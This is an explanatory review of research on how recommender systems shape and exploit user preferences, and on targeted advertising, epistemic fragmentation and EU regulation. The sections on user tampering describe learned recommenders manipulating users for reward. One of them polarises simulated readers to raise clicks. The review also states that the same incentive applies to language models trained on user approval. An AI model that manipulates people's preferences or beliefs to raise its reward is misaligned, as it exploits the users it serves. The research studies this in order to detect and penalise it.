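In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues proposed an earlier model in which clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it and not clicking lowers it. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a user's interest in an item becomes extreme if the system keeps showing it forever. In their simulations, more accurate systems produced extreme interests faster, while random recommendations slowed this but did not prevent it. They propose continually adding new items and limiting how often each one appears. Kalimeris and colleagues object that this model treats all items as unrelated, so nothing can be inferred from a user's reaction to one item about their interest in similar ones.

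*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) shows how changes in a user's taste can make a recommender look better than it is. In the paper's model, recommending an item strengthens whatever liking or dislike the user already has for it. Affinity for an item runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a user's affinity for folk music is 0.5, and each song moves their taste by a tenth of their current affinity. If the system plays only folk, their affinity reaches 0.83 after ten songs and 0.97 after twenty. The system could have achieved this with almost any music the user mildly liked, so high ratings at the end don't show that it chose well at the start.

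Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose that recommenders instead aim to suggest things people enjoy while leaving their tastes roughly unchanged. Their method mixes items whose effects on taste approximately cancel out. It requires a varied catalogue and a good estimate of the user's initial tastes, which is hard to get because every recommendation made to measure those tastes also changes them. They also mention that boredom works in the opposite direction, since many people would want something else after twenty folk songs, but neither their model nor Facebook's includes this effect.

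Two of the Facebook researchers later helped build a model in which tastes can settle. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), each user has an underlying taste that pulls their preferences back towards it. Consuming an item still draws users towards similar items, but the two pulls can balance. The earlier result that tastes never settle therefore depends on leaving out any such underlying taste.

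In this model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but users who ignore its suggestions may find harmful items elsewhere. If tastes are fixed, the recommender's best policy is to show whatever people are most likely to click, whether or not it is penalised for harm, because each click keeps them away from harmful items. But if tastes can change, an exciting but acceptable video might lead someone to want worse ones.

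Chee and colleagues tested this with tastes estimated from MovieLens ratings. They counted a film as harmful if the website IMDb rated it "severe" for violence, swearing or another parental concern. For science fiction, a policy that assumed fixed tastes led to clicks 75 per cent of the time and harmful choices 5.4 per cent of the time. A policy that allowed for changing tastes raised clicks to 81 per cent and cut harmful choices to 3.7 per cent. For fantasy films, a simpler method did about as well. As in the earlier models, the researchers chose how strongly films change people's tastes.

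Another common suggestion is to let the system experiment more. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, find that systems which mostly repeat what has worked can polarise tastes, and that more experimentation reduces this. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that when it is unclear what someone will like, varied recommendations both help the system learn and widen what the person sees. Users can also protect themselves by declining some recommendations, which *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models as a way to limit how far their opinions drift.

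Simulations can also make recommenders appear to cause changes that would have happened anyway. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. Each person's habits became less varied over time, however much they relied on recommendations, but those who relied on them more generally ended up with more varied habits, especially in music.

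Simulated people who ignored all recommendations also narrowed their habits, probably because the model had them choose mostly from popular items and things they had consumed before. The recommender therefore cannot be the whole cause. It more clearly affected which products sold. On Amazon, greater reliance on recommendations generally concentrated purchases on fewer products, although the concentration levelled off over time.

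### Two field experiments on feedback loops

Field experiments can test the assumption of drift. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports one with 8 million users of an Indian short-video platform. For 2 million of them, the platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts. Kalra focused on "toxic" political posts, meaning those that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority.

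Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts and spent 35 per cent less time on the platform. Their chance of sharing a toxic post they saw rose by 18 per cent, though it should have fallen if exposure quickly strengthens a taste. Users who had previously seen very few toxic posts saw about 13 a month with the random feed instead of 10, but did not share more of them.

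Both results are consistent with fairly stable tastes, and a survey afterwards found no clear difference in political attitudes. Kalra also estimates that a 1 per cent cut in exposure reduces sharing by only 0.16 per cent, but the model behind that figure assumes fixed tastes. A month may be too short to undo tastes that formed over years, and three extra posts are a small dose. People may also share a rare post more readily because they have fewer others to choose from. The experiment is therefore good evidence against rapid drift in tastes in this setting, but weaker evidence against slow drift.

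*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, June 2026) describes an experiment in which a feedback loop defeated an attempt to help users sleep. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. For a random 10 per cent of users, the platform raised these videos' scores between one and five in the morning until one appeared in the user's feed. The campaign lasted about a week.

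Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Only 18 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second received a reminder. Even so, during the campaign the first group used the app 14.75 per cent more than the second in the small hours, and 2.18 per cent more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, its late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher, so the reminder might have left users who meant to sleep at eleven worse off.

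The mix of recommendations also changed during the campaign and for weeks afterwards, with games, anime and sport taking up a slightly larger share and books and news a smaller one. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content to detect their interest in it. The reminders made the system show them some, and when they responded well, it recommended more content of the kinds that celebrity fans tend to watch.

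On this account, the system discovered an existing taste rather than creating a new one. Two findings support the idea that the system learned something. The change in the feed lasted, and there was no effect on live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking did not control. But the share of celebrity videos rose much less than the share of games. The platform's ranking also depends on the time of day, so people who stayed up later for any reason might have received more of whatever it usually shows at night. Luo and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out a general rise in enthusiasm for the platform. The experiment also cannot rule out a change in taste, because it recorded only what people saw and watched.

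The result complicates the advice to make recommenders experiment more. Experimentation may stop a system from narrowing what it shows, but it can also uncover new ways to keep people watching. Luo and colleagues point out that platforms could deliberately run similar campaigns to find unmet demand, and acknowledge that this conflicts with the campaign's original purpose. They did not measure whether the users who stayed up later were glad they had.

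## Recommenders rewarded for changing their users' preferences

Users' tastes can drift even when a recommender doesn't account for it, as in Facebook's model. But if some tastes produce more clicks than others, a recommender designed to maximise engagement over months can get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes than by serving the ones they already have.

Engineers build such systems with *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most total reward, including reward that comes much later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note that YouTube, Meta and others have improved their recommendations this way. They add that nobody had yet measured how often real recommenders change preferences in undesirable ways.

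### A click now or more clicks later

Suppose a music app earns a point whenever a listener finishes a track it recommends. One listener has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a pop song and a 30 per cent chance of finishing a jazz track. Hearing one jazz track, finished or not, raises his chance of finishing the next one to 80 per cent.

| First track | Second track | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
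| Pop | Pop | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Pop | Jazz | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Jazz | Pop | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Jazz | Jazz | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

A short-sighted system, which maximises only the next point, plays pop both times. A system that maximises the total plays jazz, which scores 0.2 points less than pop on the first track but 0.3 more on the second. Over ten tracks, pop scores 5.0 points and jazz 7.5. Even if one hearing raised his chance of finishing a jazz track to only 55 per cent, jazz would have the higher total from the sixth track on.

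A system can also gain by making people more predictable. It is harder to choose music for someone who mildly likes ten kinds, depending on their mood, than for someone who always wants the same kind.

### From feedback loops to user tampering

In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) describe a recommender as an agent whose reward depends on what its user does. The designers choose the reward, and the software learns which actions produce it. It might offer the user something valuable, exploit a mental shortcut, deceive the user with clickbait, or make them watch an advertisement before a video. Burr and colleagues warn that repeated interactions could also change people's beliefs or make them addicted. The software doesn't need to understand psychology to do any of this, because a company that keeps testing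 variations can find an effective trick by chance and keep it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by making better predictions, by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, or by driving away the users it predicts badly. The same problem can arise wherever training uses human feedback, including in language models trained on users' approval.

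Krueger and colleagues point out that the training method can hide such an incentive. In the music example, rewarding each track separately hides the later benefit of playing jazz. They tested how well this works by using a game in which software repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. The training counted only the current round, so the software should have learned not to cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

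The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the software often learned to cooperate. Copies that had happened to cooperate earlier later benefited from it, so they scored well and were copied.

In a simulated news service, the same addition made predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Krueger and colleagues had built these effects into the simulation, so the result shows only that a new training method can strengthen them. Moving the copies between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the news service.

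Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define the problem more strictly. They say a recommender exploits *user tampering* if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition avoids the question of what software intends, but nobody can retrain a real platform's system in such a world.

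Researchers simulated a recommender that offered each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on one from either other source. Each right-wing article tended to raise that user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones, up to 75 per cent. The recommender had no information about this effect but learned to use it. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions and the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, then switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists mostly centrist articles, because no article would polarise them.

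Showing the left-wing user right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose each one raises the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article by a tenth of its current value. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, but seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18.

However, a simple alternative earned about as much reward as the learned strategy. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then kept to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training still led to the polarising strategy even though a safer one was available. The similar rewards also suggest that a company might lose little by giving up deliberate polarisation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because random recommendations also polarise some users by chance.

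### Estimating and penalising a change in preferences

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies forecast how a recommender would change people's preferences before they release it. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of the items that existing recommenders offered and the ones that users chose.
2. Train a model to estimate each user's current preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training relies on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, and adjusts the estimates until the rule predicts the choices in the records.
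3. Simulate the new recommender. The model estimates a user's preferences, the recommender offers a list, the model picks an item, and the result becomes part of the user's history for the next round.
4. Repeat this for many users and compare the preferences they end up with.

The rule in the second step is that people usually choose what they like more. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary, and it does not account for lapses of self-control.

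A forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad, so Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with two baselines they consider fairly safe: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could see and consider everything available, but no such person exists.

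The distance from a baseline is

D = Σ (x·u − x·b)

where x describes each item the user chose, u is the user's preferences at that point, and b is the baseline preferences. D is large if the user chooses things they would not have valued under the baseline. In the music example, if the chance of finishing a track measures its value, the second jazz track is worth 0.8 by the listener's new tastes and 0.3 by his old ones, so it adds 0.5 to the distance.

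To penalise such changes, they train the recommender to maximise the sum of the choices' values under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those the user would have had after a random feed. If random recommendations would have left the listener's tastes unchanged, two pop songs score 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 and two jazz tracks score 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.3, so the system now plays pop.

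Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. All users started with about the same preferences. Users whose preferences lay in two other regions of the circle chose more consistently, which made them more profitable. Users also gradually adopted preferences that suited what they expected to see. The table gives average totals, calculated with full knowledge of how the users' preferences changed.

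| Value of users' choices | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted with penalty | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-term system without a penalty drew users into one small region. Engagement was high, but users' choices were worth almost nothing when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30 per cent, which few companies would consider small. The penalised systems were also bound to do well on the sum because they were trained to maximise it. Whether users were better off depends on whether the baselines are good.

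In practice, a company would have only a model of its users learned from its records. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained the long-term systems against such a model and then tested them on the "true" simulated users. The sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. A company relying on the learned model would still have chosen the better system, but it would have estimated the unpenalised one's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

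Real people would be harder to model, because their preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and earlier recommenders may have influenced them. A company could measure the random-feed baseline directly by showing some users random posts, as Kalra's experiment in India did. But this would reduce viewing time, so the company has a reason to prefer a simulation.

### Why short-sighted systems also change people

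In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, rewarding a recommender only for the next click reduced the shift in users' preferences but did not prevent it. The system still showed people some things more than others, and their preferences adjusted, although training did not reward the system for this.

It is also hard to make a system truly short-sighted. In Krueger and colleagues' game, a standard learning algorithm kept cooperating in three of five runs even without population-based training, because its past and present choices were closely correlated. A company can also restore the long-term incentive through how it chooses which recommender to keep. Suppose it tests 20 short-sighted recommenders for a month each and keeps the one with the most engagement. If one happens to make its users easier to please, it has an advantage, even though none of the 20 plans ahead.

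In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much of the improvement in click rates comes from exploiting users' weaknesses. They found that short-sighted systems can also learn manipulative patterns from old data.

### Measuring manipulation in simulated users

Before any recommendations, Zhu and colleagues had each simulated user score every item on its own. The highest-scoring items counted as that user's *favourites*. They counted it as manipulation if a recommender got more clicks than a ranking based on those scores, but a smaller share of its clicks went to favourites.

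In one setting, users choosing between trips rate a fast, expensive one slightly above a slow, cheap one. But if the list begins with the cheap trip and a third trip that is even slower and more expensive than the cheap one, the cheap trip looks good by comparison and gets more clicks than the fast one.

Two other settings used models of users fitted to real records, one from search queries and one from games published by the Chinese company NetEase. The table compares ranking by users' initial preferences with ranking to maximize clicks.

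| | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Search, ranked by initial preferences | 19.6% | 83.8% |
| Search, ranked for clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| Games, ranked by initial preferences | 43.8% | 100.0% |
| Games, ranked for clicks | 55.2% | 56.8% |

In the search setting, the extra clicks came with a drop in clicks on favourites, from about 16 to 13 for every 100 items shown.

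These cases are extreme because the click-maximising rankings were produced with direct access to the model of the user. Three ordinary ranking algorithms, trained on an equal mix of data from the two search rankings, had click rates of only 20.1 to 20.3 per cent, and 72 to 75 per cent of their clicks went to favourites. They imitated the click-maximising ranking more closely as its share of their training data grew.

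Zhu and colleagues conclude that recommenders can heavily manipulate real users, but their study had no human participants. A model fitted to records may predict clicks well and still be wrong about how someone would react to an unfamiliar ranking, or what they would have preferred at the start. In the games setting, the simulated users' preferences also changed a great deal under both rankings. On a scale from 0 (the same favourites) to 1 (entirely different ones), they shifted by 0.65 under the ranking by initial preferences and by 0.77 under the one that maximised clicks.

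Researchers outside a company can look for signs of the same problem in public data. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses ratings of Amazon books to study whether it has become harder for customers to change their preferences. Its measure, *Barrier-to-Exit*, is roughly the effort customers need to show the system that their tastes have changed. A rising barrier would be consistent with a company profiting from predictable customers. It could also arise because customers have longer histories, since someone with ten years of thrillers needs many romances to outweigh them. Kalra's 2025 experiment involved real users, but its design could not show whether the platform's recommender gained from changing their tastes.

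Another of Zhu and colleagues' simulations shows how hard it is to decide what counts as manipulation. For the first nine rounds, a recommender that planned ahead got fewer clicks than one that followed users' initial preferences, but after that it got more. Of the planner's clicks, 28 per cent were on topics users had favoured at the start, compared with 67 per cent for the other. But the planner gained by moving users to topics whose items were better and took up less of their limited time. This counts as manipulation under the measure because users did not initially favour those topics, though some people might be grateful for the change.

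### Which preferences should judge the change

Suppose the music app gradually leads its listener to enjoy jazz, and a video app leads another man to gamble by showing him betting videos. Most people would approve of the first change and object to the second. But if the chances of finishing the videos are the same as those for the tracks, the figures are identical in both cases. Two of the new items are worth 0.6 by either man's initial tastes and 1.6 by his later tastes, while two of the familiar ones are worth 1.0 by either set of tastes.

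| Standard | Led to enjoy jazz | Led to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tastes | A loss | A loss |
| Later tastes | A gain | A gain |
| Preferences about changing | Probably welcome, if he knows about it | Probably unwelcome |

If we judge a recommender by the tastes its users had before using it, we count it as harmful when it turns a man into a gambler, but also when it leads someone to discover jazz. Dean and Morgenstern propose rewarding recommenders for leaving tastes unchanged, which would give a recommender an incentive to withhold jazz from someone who was becoming interested in it on his own. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to change people without adding one to keep them the same, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

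Judging a recommender by its users' later tastes rewards it for changing those tastes in its favor. A gambler who regrets his habit might condemn it, but one who has come to love betting would approve. The system would therefore score best if it changed him so thoroughly that he had no regrets.

The two cases are hard to separate partly because tastes for videos and songs leave out most of what people care about. The gambler may lose money he needed for the rent, whereas the jazz listener loses very little. Counting those losses would separate the cases whether we judge by each man's earlier preferences or his later ones. It would not settle the case of a rich man who can afford his gambling losses and now enjoys little else. The random-feed baseline might not help either, because random recommendations would also create gamblers if betting videos are common and habit-forming.

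Franklin and colleagues argue that people's preferences about what they prefer, and about how their preferences form, should also count. Asked in advance, many people would like to broaden their taste in music, but few would like to acquire a taste for gambling. A listener might welcome a playlist called "An introduction to jazz" but resent a hidden plan to increase his listening time, even if both left him with the same taste. Franklin and colleagues discuss the view that hidden influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have their preferences.

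This standard comes closest to most people's judgement of the two cases, but it is incomplete. People have no opinion in advance about most of the ways their tastes could change. Someone eager for new experiences might also agree to try gambling. A recommender could also change these higher-level preferences, for example by leading the gambler to see himself as a natural risk-taker. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak higher-level preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a man who thinks he ought to like jazz but finds it boring should still get some pop.

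*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. All of them may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Designers therefore have to choose which mistake to risk, and they can choose differently for different subjects. Keeping someone from discovering jazz does much less harm than turning someone into a gambler, so a platform could reasonably let its recommendations change users' taste in music while taking care not to increase their interest in betting.

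## Advertisements no one else can see: targeted advertising and epistemic fragmentation

If a video app leads a man towards gambling, his friends might warn him, but only if they know what the app is showing him. They usually don't, because their own feeds are different. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) argue in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* that this isolation makes people easier to harm and the harm harder to regulate. They focus on targeted advertising, in which platforms use data about people to decide who sees which advertisement, but they expect the same problem wherever software personalises what people see.

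They define a person's *personal context* as who the person is, including their circumstances, interests and values, together with what a platform shows them. Epistemic fragmentation means that people cannot see one another's personal contexts.

### A newspaper page and a targeted advertisement

Everyone who buys a printed newspaper sees the same advertisements. A financial adviser who comes across one for a fraudulent tax scheme can report it, although she would never fall for it herself. Online, the fraudster can aim the same advertisement at people in financial difficulty. The adviser never sees it, and the people who do are less likely to recognise the fraud.

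This matters because advertising regulators have long relied on complaints. According to Milano and colleagues, complaints about exploitative advertisements come mostly from people with relevant expertise or interests, not from the victims. In *The Conversation*, Milano gives the example of a 2015 London Underground poster that showed a model in a bikini and asked passengers whether they were "beach body ready". Hundreds of thousands of people probably saw it, 378 complained to the regulator, and a ban followed. Milano suggests that there might have been no complaints if the company could have shown the poster only to people who liked its message.

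A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100,000 people see the tax advertisement, and each financial adviser among them has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If 100 of the viewers are advisers, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent. If targeting leaves only two advisers among the viewers, the chance is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent.

Milano and colleagues argue for this mechanism but do not measure it. A direct test would compare complaints about the same advertisement when everyone sees it and when only a targeted group does.

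### Four kinds of harm

Milano and colleagues divide the harms of advertising into four kinds. Two depend on an ad's content, and two on the context in which a person sees it or fails to see it. The last column of the table adds what an outsider would have to know to notice each harm.

| Harm | Example | What an outsider would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | A car advertisement uses a sexist stereotype | What the advertisement contains |
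| Omitted essential content | Someone never receives an urgent public health notice | What that person has not seen |
| Exploitative context | Gambling advertisements reach people addicted to gambling | Who receives the advertisements |
| Deprived context | A jobseeker sees no advertisements for jobs nearby | What other jobseekers see |

Harmful content is the only one of the four that is visible in the advertisement itself. An exploitative context is the closest to a recommender that profits from its users' weaknesses. A gambling advertisement that exploits one person might be harmless to most people, so reading it wouldn't reveal the problem.

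### Why this is not a filter bubble

A filter bubble limits the range of what a person sees. Someone who sees advertisements for cars, novels, charities and several political parties is not in a filter bubble, but may have no idea that their neighbour sees mostly advertisements for payday loans. Conversely, readers of a partisan newspaper may see a narrow range of views, but they all know what the other readers see.

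Filter bubbles and epistemic fragmentation therefore need different remedies. More varied content could counter a filter bubble, but it would not show people what others see. Milano and colleagues add that filter bubbles may polarise people less than researchers once thought. Even if they had no polarising effect, people who cannot see each other's advertisements would still be unable to look out for each other.

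### How isolation hides exploitation

In Heidhues and Kőszegi's example, a bank that learns which customers overdraw by accident raises their fee from 50 cents to $2 for each dollar overdrawn. A customer who compared statements with a friend might discover that the friend pays a quarter as much. Customers who see only their own fee would take $2 to be the standard price.

Comparison would also help the shoppers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, who lose money because they don't realise what the platform knows about them. It would do less for the man who means to sleep at eleven, since he already knows his weakness, though he might still benefit from a friend who noticed what was keeping him up. Isolation therefore matters most when people don't know how a company is exploiting them.

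Targeting can also make a harmful message seem normal. If a sexist advertisement reaches only people who agree with its stereotype, they are unlikely to object or to hear anyone else object.

### Why awareness and central monitoring fall short

One common response is to tell people why they are seeing an advertisement and give them some control over it. Milano and colleagues object that the explanation covers only one person's advertisements. A woman can learn from it that an employer chose her age group, but not that men of the same age saw better jobs. People who enjoy gambling advertisements have little reason to look for an explanation. Explanations can also backfire by revealing uses of data that people find unacceptable, and checking them takes up some of the time that targeting is supposed to save.

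The other response is for platforms and regulators to look for harmful advertisements themselves. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority, for example, has used software that imitates child users to see which advertisements a child would receive. But there are too many advertisements for people to inspect, and automated checks are poor at judging context. Detecting omissions would require records of what each kind of user sees, which raises privacy concerns. Central monitoring also leaves platforms and regulators to decide what counts as harmful, whereas complaints such as those about the Underground poster help keep the rules in line with public opinion.

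Milano and colleagues call this arrangement the *monitoring model*, because each person deals only with the monitor. In their alternative, the *civic model*, people and organisations can see parts of others' personal contexts, check the monitor's work and help change the rules. A regulator would still set and enforce standards.

### Who receives the bad advertisements

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) measured how unevenly advertisements reach people. For three months, a browser extension recorded the advertisements that 132 active participants saw in their desktop Facebook feeds. Human raters then classified 32,587 of these.

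Participants disliked about half of the advertisements that raters had classed as deceptive, clickbait or probably against Facebook's rules, compared with 29 per cent of neutral ones. Thirty-six participants received 80 per cent of all views of deceptive advertisements, while 80 per cent of views of neutral ones were spread across 60 participants. The share of advertisements that were problematic, a category that also included sensitive subjects such as gambling and weight loss, was about 5 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones.

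Facebook's own algorithm seems to have contributed to the differences between demographic groups. The differences persisted among the 22 per cent of problematic advertisements whose advertisers had made every adult in the United States eligible to see them.

Some of the concentration could be chance, because the sample contained only 542 deceptive advertisements, or about four per participant. The study also didn't record whether anyone lost money, or test whether people would have been safer if others could see their feeds. But it supports part of the argument, because participants could not have discovered this pattern from their own feeds. The researchers found it only by combining many feeds.

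### When people cannot name what is happening to them

Milano and Prunkl argue in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* that isolation can also stop people from understanding their own experience. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *hermeneutical injustice* for cases where people cannot make sense of an important part of their lives because of a gap in the ideas available to them. Her example is Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Wood understood what had happened to her after speaking to Lin Farley, whose students had been comparing similar experiences in a seminar at Cornell University.

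Milano and Prunkl describe three steps that isolation can block:

- *Formation*: people compare experiences, notice a pattern and name it. If each of them sees a different feed, they may never notice that there is a pattern.
- *Uptake*: the wider society adopts the idea. Platforms often moderate content using fixed categories, which leaves users few ways to add their own.
- *Application*: a person recognises that the idea fits their own case. A woman may know that sex discrimination exists without realising that it explains why she sees only low-paid jobs.

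Milano and Prunkl's examples support the last step more than the first. Discrimination already has a name, but the woman lacks evidence of it. They acknowledge that people often recognise a missing idea only in retrospect, which makes this part of the argument hard to test. They also point out that the internet has made it easier than ever for people in marginalised groups to find each other, and that the anonymity of a fragmented environment can help people explore new ideas without fear. It is therefore unclear whether personalisation has made such injustice more common overall.

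Two of their cases also complicate the argument for civic monitoring. Researchers, not the people affected, found that Google showed fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs to users whose settings listed them as female, and that a US health-care algorithm underestimated the needs of black patients. This fits the claim that isolated people cannot see such patterns. But a shared view might not have been enough to reveal them, since someone had to calculate the statistical differences. Experts with good data may be better than ordinary viewers at finding omissions, though viewers may be better at objecting to content.

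### Blurring the target

Milano and colleagues suggest four remedies, none of which they consider sufficient alone. The mildest is *noisy targeting*, which means allowing only broad categories or deliberately including some people outside the target group. In the tax example, choosing a tenth of the 100,000 viewers at random would add about ten advisers to the two already there, raising the chance of a report from 10 per cent to about 46 per cent.

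Noise would help less when an advertisement is exploitative because of its context. An outsider who saw a gambling advertisement would have no reason to suspect that most of the other viewers were addicts. Milano and colleagues recognise this limit and say that people would also need information about the context.

Meta has introduced something similar for a different purpose. In 2022, it settled a US government case about discrimination in housing advertisements by agreeing to make each advertisement's audience more like the group eligible to see it. The settlement measures the gap as

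variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

with one term for each group. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40 per cent of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta's system responds by raising or lowering the bids it makes on the advertiser's behalf for different users.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical advertisements with and without this system. The system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement counts views rather than people, so Meta could meet its terms by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same users. An alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than Meta's method. Neither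 method reduces the epistemic fragmentation, because users still can't tell who else has seen an advertisement.

The second remedy is a quota of untargeted views. If regulators required half of an advertisement's views to be untargeted, for example, the chance of a report in the tax example would rise to about 93 per cent. The EU instead lets individuals opt out of profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, explains that the largest platforms must offer a version of their recommender that does not use profiling, and that this requirement also covers advertisements. The EU's board of data protection authorities (EDPB) says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms should not nudge people away from this option and should stop profiling them while it is on.

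Turning off profiling protects people who do it, but, as with other measures that rely on awareness, the people most at risk may never change the setting. A financial adviser who turned profiling off might see a few more of the advertisements meant for other people, but she still wouldn't know who usually receives them.

### Partial bans

Some members of the European Parliament wanted the Digital Services Act to ban all advertising based on profiling. The final law bans it only when the profiling uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, or when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a child.

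In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested the ban on profiling children. In December 2025, they ran three pairs of automated TikTok accounts in Germany for an hour a day over ten days. The accounts in each pair had the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming, but one was registered as 16 or 17 years old and the other as 20 or 21. An AI model classified the videos, and its labels for the type of advertisement matched those of human raters about 90 per cent of the time.

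| | Aged 16–17 | Aged 20–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements bought from TikTok | 28 | 515 |
| Share matching the account's interest | 14% | 21% |
| Promotion by creators and brands | 237 | 566 |
| Share matching the account's interest | 92% | 80% |

TikTok seems to have followed the ban. But the law defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote, so it does not cover content that companies pay influencers directly to post. Most of the commercial content shown to the younger accounts was of this kind.

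Solarova and colleagues describe the close match between the promotions and the accounts' interests as profiling. TikTok's ordinary recommender would be expected to produce the same match, because the accounts watched, liked and saved only videos on their chosen subject. The result doesn't show that TikTok or the influencers singled out children. Still, a 16-year-old interested in make-up would receive a stream of make-up promotion whether or not anyone intended it. Milano and colleagues had warned that even a complete ban on targeted advertising would not end fragmentation if platforms still personalised the content around the advertisements, and in this study the personalised content was itself advertising.

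The ban on using sensitive data has also run into problems. AI Forensics' *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025) examined advertisements that large companies had run on X since September 2023. It found that TotalEnergies had excluded people interested in Green politicians, and that Dell had targeted people by interest in particular medicines, sexual orientation and faith. The researchers looked only at large advertisers because X had not given them automated access to its records, so they could not estimate how common the practice was. In July 2025, nine organisations filed a complaint based on the findings, according to EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X* (2025).

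### Public records of advertisements

The fourth remedy is to rebuild a public view of what people see. Milano and colleagues cite the Citizen Browser project by The Markup, a news organisation, which planned to pay a representative sample of people to share what platforms showed them. They report that Facebook moved to shut it down on privacy grounds. Ali and colleagues' panel shows the approach can work on a small scale.

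The EU has relied more on *advertising repositories*, public databases that the largest platforms and search engines must keep. For each advertisement, the repository must give the content, the advertiser, who paid, when it ran, its main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The record must stay available for a year after the advertisement last appears. If a platform removes an advertisement for breaking the law or the platform's rules, the repository gives the reason but not the content, which makes it harder for outsiders to study what platforms remove.

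According to Civitates' *Grantee Spotlight*, AI Forensics' investigation began when a researcher named Bouchaud downloaded personal data from X and found an advertisement whose targeting implied that Bouchaud was on the far right. X's ad repository lists the keywords that advertisers choose, so AI Forensics could check how companies had targeted other people, as the civic model requires. Meta's repository gives only basic demographic information.

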